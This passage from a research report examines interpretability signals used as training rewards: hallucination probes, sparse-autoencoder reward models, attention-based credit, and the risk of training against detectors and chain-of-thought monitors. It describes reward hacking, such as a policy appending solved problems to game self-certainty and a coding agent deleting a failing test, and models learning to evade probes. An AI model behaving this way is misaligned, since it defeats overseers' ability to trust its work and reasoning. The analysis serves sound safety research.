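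The remaining 35 points came from placing the repairs in the response while the policy was still writing it. After an early correction, the policy doesn't build on the false claim, and it may also become more careful in general. Without reinforcement learning, the model already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, a little over half of the total, using the same probes and repairs placed in the text.

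Even the full system leaves many errors in place. Of every 100 hallucinations by the trained policy, the probes detected about 56. The policy corrected about 12 of these, retracted 20 and mishandled 24.

The evaluation used Gemini 2.5 Pro with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes will learn to accept it too, and the evaluation will miss the error. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this and checked samples by hand. All the figures come from the company that developed the method. A test by another group, with a different fact-checker and model, would be stronger evidence.

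Prasad and colleagues also tested the reward probes without training Gemma. They had it write 256 repairs for each flagged claim, then selected one either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade its own repairs from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's hidden states evidently held information about the quality of the repairs that its written grades didn't reflect.

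Using the probes was also far cheaper than using Gemini. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. (The company's own post, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, puts the cost of all 360 steps at about $2,500, which doesn't fit the paper's figure.)

### Side effects, and the probe as a monitor

The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per response, almost as many as the original's 63.6, so it did not reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims. With repairs placed in the text, the number fell to 59.1. Gemini rated the trained policy's responses better in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, which is effectively a tie.

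Scores on ten standard benchmarks mostly stayed within a point of the original. The exception was MMLU, a knowledge test, where the score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is probably real, and it matters somewhat because the method is meant to improve factual accuracy. Repeated or severe repairs occasionally made the rest of a response degenerate.

Prasad and colleagues also ran the localization and classification probes on the trained policy's own hidden states to check whether the probes still worked as monitors. Without repairs in the text, 88% of the flagged claims were real hallucinations, and the probes caught 61% of all hallucinations. With repairs, the figures were 85% and 56%. The probes therefore still work as monitors, though they miss many hallucinations.

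These figures don't show whether training weakened it. Before training, the classification probe scored 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but that test used the original model's hidden states and Gemini's own boundaries between claims. Training also never rewarded the policy for changing what these two probes detected, so it put less pressure on them than on the reward probes.

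The test of the reward probes is therefore more important. The probes selected equally good repairs when applied to the trained policy's hidden states instead of the frozen copy's. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was easier for the policy than changing its representations. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one training run of 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization could change it.

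### Reward models made of readable features

A probe finds only the property it was trained to find. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of properties and learns its own dictionary of features. It turns a hidden state $x$ into feature strengths $z$ and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

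The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the vector $b$ are learned, and TopK sets all but the $K$ largest strengths to zero. Training minimizes the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialize. People or other models can try to name a feature from the texts that activate it.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model called SARM on such features. They train the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle of a Llama model, discard the later layers, and compute the reward as a weighted sum:

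$$r = \sum_i w_i\,z_i$$

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Suppose three are active, with strengths of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of +0.8, +0.7 and −0.9. They contribute +1.6, +0.7 and −2.7, so the reward is −0.4. If the third feature stands for harmful advice, a developer can see why the response scored badly, which they could not see with an ordinary reward model.

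The version built from that Llama model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response. The best ordinary reward model of similar origin scored 71.8. Most of the difference came from one of the six categories, questions with several equally good answers. SARM scored lower on safety, at 91.3 compared with 94.2. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the overall score to 68.4, so the trained features contribute to SARM's accuracy.

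Zhang, Shi and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety-related feature. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety questions and barely changed for everything else. A developer could adjust a reward model this way without retraining it.

However, the explanations are only as good as the feature names, which GPT-4o wrote. It described one feature with a positive weight as "ethical considerations", but the sentences that activate this feature include an offer to answer further questions. A policy trained with SARM might learn to end every response with such an offer as an easy way to earn reward. The experiments tested only the reward model and did not train a policy with it.

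*Policy optimization over SAE features* (2025), a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS workshop, suggests that preference training may have a similar problem in general. It uses reinforcement learning to steer a model's sparse features, as an alternative to the usual training on human preferences. It reports a causal explanation, in terms of the model's internal features, of why preference training influences "style over alignment". If the finding holds for large models, a rise in preference scores could partly reflect a more pleasing manner, and sparse features could help show which behaviours had changed.

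Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes to use a reward model's internals to repair it. The idea is that reward models see few examples of unusual situations, so the circuits (groups of neurons that work together) that handle these situations remain poorly trained, and policies learn to exploit them. The method would find circuits that are more active on rare cases than on common ones, change their activity to confirm that they affect the reward, and rank them by a vulnerability score:

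$$\text{Vuln}(c) = \alpha\,(1-\text{Consist}(c)) + \beta\,\text{Sens}(c) + \gamma\,(1-\text{Cov}(c))$$

Here Consist measures how similarly circuit $c$ responds to similar rare inputs, Sens measures how much a small disturbance of the circuit changes the reward, and Cov is the share of rare inputs that activate the circuit. Developers would then generate extra training examples that activate the most vulnerable circuits and penalize erratic activity in those circuits.

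This is a position paper, and Liu reports no experiments. Some details would have to be settled first. Liu describes high consistency as a sign that a circuit is exploitable, but in the formula it counts as a sign of safety. The extra examples also need correct target rewards, which are hardest to obtain for rare situations. A first test could check whether the score, computed before any policy training, identifies the inputs that a policy later exploits.

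## Whether a signal keeps its meaning once it is used in training

A reward model with exploitable circuits is one example of a general problem that economists call Goodhart's law. Every reward stands in for a property the developer wants but can't measure directly. A signal that tracks this property well before training may track it badly afterwards, because training favours any behaviour that raises the signal, whether or not it has the property.

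Suppose an attention score runs from 0 to 1, and 100 responses from an untrained policy fall into three groups:

| Responses | Attention score | How many are soundly reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.7 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 20 |

Of the 50 responses with high scores, 80% are sound, so the score seems to be a good guide to soundness. If we then train on the score alone, with a drift penalty of strength $\kappa$, the best policy again weights each response by $\exp(\text{score}/\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the average score rises from 0.47 to 0.62 and the share of sound responses rises from 60% to 65%. With a weaker penalty, $\kappa = 0.1$, the average score reaches 0.83, but the share of sound responses falls to 35%.

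A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. In this example, the policy doesn't have to discover a new way to raise the score, because the ten misleading responses were there from the start. How soon the decline comes depends on how strongly training optimizes the signal, which varies a great deal among the methods in this report.

### How much pressure each use applies

| Use of attention | What it determines | Does gradient flow through the attention? | Does it change a response's total reward? |
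|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a reward by a frozen reward model's attention | Each token's share | No | No |
| Weighting credit by the policy's attention | The size of each token's update | No | No |
| Rewarding attention | Part of the reward | No | Yes |
| Adding a loss on attention | The attention map | Yes | No, but it adds a second objective |

Suppose a reward model attends heavily to the phrase "in summary". Under Attention Based Credit, adding the phrase to a response that scores 2.0 leaves the total reward at 2.0, unless the reward model also scores the new response higher. The phrase can still take a large share of that total, and PPO ignores rewards assigned to earlier tokens when it evaluates a later one, so the policy may learn to use the phrase even where it does no good. This pressure is limited because any share the phrase gains comes from other tokens. The reward model's attention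 to a given text also stays the same throughout training, although the policy may drift towards texts unlike those the reward model learned from. Overfitting should therefore be little worse than in ordinary training, as a limited check by Chan and colleagues suggests.

With a detached credit weight, the attention comes from the policy, which changes during training, but the weight mostly amplifies a correlation with correctness that already exists. Suppose later tokens attend strongly to the words "let me define", and a method multiplies the advantage of those words by 1.5. Half of the rollouts are correct, with advantages of +1, and half are wrong, with advantages of −1. If the phrase appears in 60% of the correct rollouts and 40% of the wrong ones, the net push on its probability is proportional to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under GRPO and 0.3 with the extra weight. If it appears equally often in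 both, the net push is zero either way.

The attention heads may still change function as their parameters change, and the method would then amplify the wrong tokens. Nie and colleagues' check on the stability of their heads doesn't settle this, because those updates didn't use attention as a signal.

An attention reward favours any text that scores well, and GRPO can give even a small one a large effect. Suppose a policy answers questions about images, and the reward is 1 for a right answer plus 0.01 times an attention score. If all four rollouts are right and their attention scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the rewards are 1.002, 1.002, 1.002 and 1.006. The advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth, exactly as if attention were the whole reward. If the fourth rollout scored well by describing an object at length and never using the description, training reinforces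 that habit.

As the policy improves, more prompts have only correct rollouts, so the attention score determines more of the updates. The separate, scaled-down advantage in *Faithful-MR1* limits this effect. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a confidence reward supports the prediction that a policy will find text that scores well for the wrong reason. Their policy raised a frozen copy's self-certainty by appending solved problems. Kiruluta and colleagues expect a similar risk from rewarding low attention entropy.

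A loss on attention can change the attention map without changing the text the model generates. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.3 on the relevant part of an image, and the value there would add 4 to the right answer's score at a weight of 1. The head then adds 1.2. If training raises the weight to 0.8 but lowers the value's effect from 4 to 1.5, the head still adds 1.2. The map now looks much better grounded in the image, but the image has no more influence on the answer than before. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained imitator networks to produce this kind of change, which shows that it is possible but not how often it happens when the loss is meant to improve answers.

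It would help to measure these pressures. If a share $p$ of rollouts has some trait, such as quoting the prompt, and an update could change each rollout's probability independently, a small step of size $\eta$ would change that share by about

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar A_{\text{with}} - \bar A_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the last two terms are the average advantages of rollouts with and without the trait. Say that 20% of rollouts quote the prompt, $\eta$ is 0.1, and quoting goes with an extra advantage of 0.1 from correctness and 0.5 from an attention reward. One update then adds about one percentage point of quoting, and five sixths of that comes from the attention reward. In a real model the same parameters affect many responses, so the formula is only a first approximation.

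Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common so that developers can change them. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Applied to an attention method, this kind of analysis could distinguish a rise in the signal caused by better answers from one caused by rewarding the signal itself.

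### The case for an untouched test

The proxy problem matters more when the signal is also used to check a model for hidden faults. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses a plan to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, as a test set. A test set is data that developers keep out of training so that a model can't score well by having learned it. An interpretability tool would similarly serve as a separate check on a model's motives and honesty. On this view, training on the tool's output would remove the independence that made it useful.

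Training on a detector can make a model that passes it more or less likely to be faulty, depending on how much the training reduces the fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of training runs produce a model with a hidden fault, and a detector catches 90% of faulty models with no false alarms. A model that passes then has a 1.1% chance of being faulty. Now suppose the developer trains on the detector, which afterwards catches only 20% of faulty models. If the fault is as common as before, a model that passes has an 8.2% chance of being faulty, not much lower than the 10% chance without a test. But if training also reduced the share of faulty models to 1%, the chance is 0.8%, slightly lower than the 1.1% from using the detector only for testing.

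The dispute is about how much of the improvement is real. The detector alone can't show this, because the pass rates look excellent in both cases (98% of models in the first and 99.8% in the second).

A detector used only for tests can still influence training. If the developer discards each model that fails and repeats the same training with a new random seed until one passes, the chance of a fault in the accepted model stays at 1.1%. But if the developer adjusts the training after each failure, the detector's results begin to affect what the training produces. This pressure is much weaker than using the detector as a reward at every step.

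Another argument is that training on internal signals leaves developers less to check. A developer who trains only on a model's behaviour can still check its chain of thought, and one who trains on both can still check its hidden states. A developer who also trains on the hidden states has no deeper signal left to check, so a mistake with internal signals is harder to catch than a mistake with an ordinary reward.

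### The case for using interpretability in training

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, argues for the other position. McGrath describes current practice as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the rewards and train again, hoping the evaluations catch everything important. He wants interpretability tools to show what each example is teaching the model during training, so that developers can choose which lessons to keep. He calls this intentional design.

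His example is a text that does basic mathematics in the speech of a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, and estimates how much the update would affect feature $i$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{i,t}\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $z_{i,t}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, $d_i$ is its direction in the hidden state, and $g_t$ is the gradient at that token. Suppose a mathematics feature has strengths of 2 and 1 in a two-token text, and the dot products of $d_i$ and $g_t$ are 0.3 and 0.1. Its score is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. A pirate feature with strengths of 3 and 1 and dot products of 0.2 at both tokens scores 0.4. The model would learn both features at about the same rate from training on this text.

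A user could then ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and the training software would find the features with matching labels and leave them out of the update. McGrath also imagines a language model with a written constitution that would review every example and determine what the trained model should generalize from it. A short instruction could affect specific parts of the network, whereas a reward is one number for a whole response. Intentional design is therefore a form of credit assignment, but it divides credit among the model's features rather than among tokens.

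According to McGrath, simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the data still favour pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. He therefore wants methods that don't oppose what the model learns from the data. This is plausible, since a small push may be enough to select the better of two ways to fit the training data equally well. But training works against that push at every step if the model can earn the reward only in the unwanted way.

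Feature labels can be wrong, as the SARM example suggested, and an instruction that relies on a wrong label would change something its author didn't intend. McGrath also points out that parts of a model can change their meaning during training, so a tool that labelled them correctly at the start may become inaccurate. This may be the hardest problem. He says current techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours, and presents shaping complex ones as a long-term goal.

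Another argument on this side is that developers have for years trained policies on the output layer of a reward model, which is very similar to a probe. The comparison is limited because a reward model reads its own hidden states rather than the policy's, and developers don't normally rely on it as an independent test for deception. It still suggests that using hidden states to compute a reward isn't harmful in itself, and that the details of how they are used matter.

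Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, considered a similar arrangement in which models get feedback on their internal computations. He asked whether this amounts to "training against the [interpretability] detection method" or to "providing feedback away from one kind of algorithm and towards another". He noted that both phrases describe the same training but suggest very different results, and concluded that only experiments could show which to expect.

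Suppose a probe detects when a model is copying its answer from a hint, and training penalizes the copying that the probe detects. If the probe's score falls, the model may have begun to calculate the answer, or it may still be copying in a way the probe misses. A researcher could test this without the probe by changing the hint and seeing whether the answer follows it. The answer should follow the hint only if the model is still copying.

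### Frozen probes and held-out measures

Training against a detector can produce a model that satisfies the detector without changing its behaviour as intended. McGrath accepts that this happens with naive methods but argues that fairly simple modifications have held up under a lot of training. His main evidence is the hallucination work by Prasad and colleagues, who ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the model and found that the probes still worked on the trained policy afterwards.

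However, a frozen copy didn't prevent the policy from gaming self-certainty. The two results may differ because the judged factors in Prasad and colleagues' reward kept misleading text from getting a high reward, or because the tasks or lengths of training were different. A run that removed those factors and kept the probes would help distinguish these explanations. Goodfire's evidence is also about probes of factual claims, not attention maps, which can change much more directly when a loss acts on them.

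For checks that must stay independent, McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This split also suits the practical requirements, since a tool that runs at every training step must use little compute, while a final test before release can be slow and thorough. For example, sparse autoencoders might serve in training, and AI agents that investigate a model's internals for a long time might serve in testing. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

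Different tools may miss the same faulty models, which is the weak point of combining them. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of faulty models. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faulty models pass both. If the second detector also misses half of the models that the first one misses, 5% pass both. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far rest on the same assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be. He has more hope for flexible tools that rest on fewer such assumptions.

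Behavioural tests, such as masking part of an image or injecting mistakes into the reasoning with a control for length, are less likely to share a probe's errors. These tests can fail too, but they measure whether the answer changes when the supposed cause changes, so they don't rely on an attention map keeping the meaning it had before training.

The independence of tests now matters in practice for outside assessors too. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo and Goodfire, on 16 November 2026. Goodfire will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo will, among other things, judge whether OpenAI could detect reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief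 executive, Sam Altman, had promised. If an assessor's findings lead OpenAI to change a training run, it would be safer for the assessor to judge the result with a tool that played no part in the change.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The chain of thought raises the same question in a simpler form, because people can read this signal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It also reports researchers' worry that this advantage may not survive changes in training methods or data, or further scaling.

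In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for what developers should document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration for now. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is a recommendation, so it doesn't establish whether every past run followed it.

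The guideline separates rewarding a model from monitoring its reasoning. Suppose a programming agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, and writes in its reasoning that it is doing so. A grader can lower the reward because the record of commands shows the deletion, and a separate monitor can read the reasoning and alert a person. The reward then discourages the cheating without directly penalizing the admission. The separation weakens if the developer removes from the training data every rollout the monitor flags, because the monitor then affects what the policy learns from.

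Read strictly, the guideline conflicts with some methods for making reasoning more faithful. AtManRL and Markovian training both reward properties of the reasoning, although neither rewards it for sounding honest to a judge, which is presumably the most dangerous version. Jia and colleagues' CoT Gradient does not change the reward, so it could work with a grader that is not given the chain of thought.

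Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to preserve its value, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indicators of trouble: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how far it can control what its reasoning contains. Models did better without written reasoning if they were better at predicting text before reinforcement learning, or if they had certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect, but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

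Developers have also broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer episodes, concentrated near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the earlier error.

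The exposure alone doesn't show whether those models' reasoning became less informative. That depends on how the reward function used the text. An 8% share could matter little if the score seldom depended on the reasoning, or a lot if the reward function consistently penalized admissions of cheating. Comparing these models with one trained without the error would answer this directly, but repeating a frontier training run would be very expensive. A cheaper first step would be to train a smaller model three times, with 0%, 8% and 100% of its reasoning exposed to the same reward.
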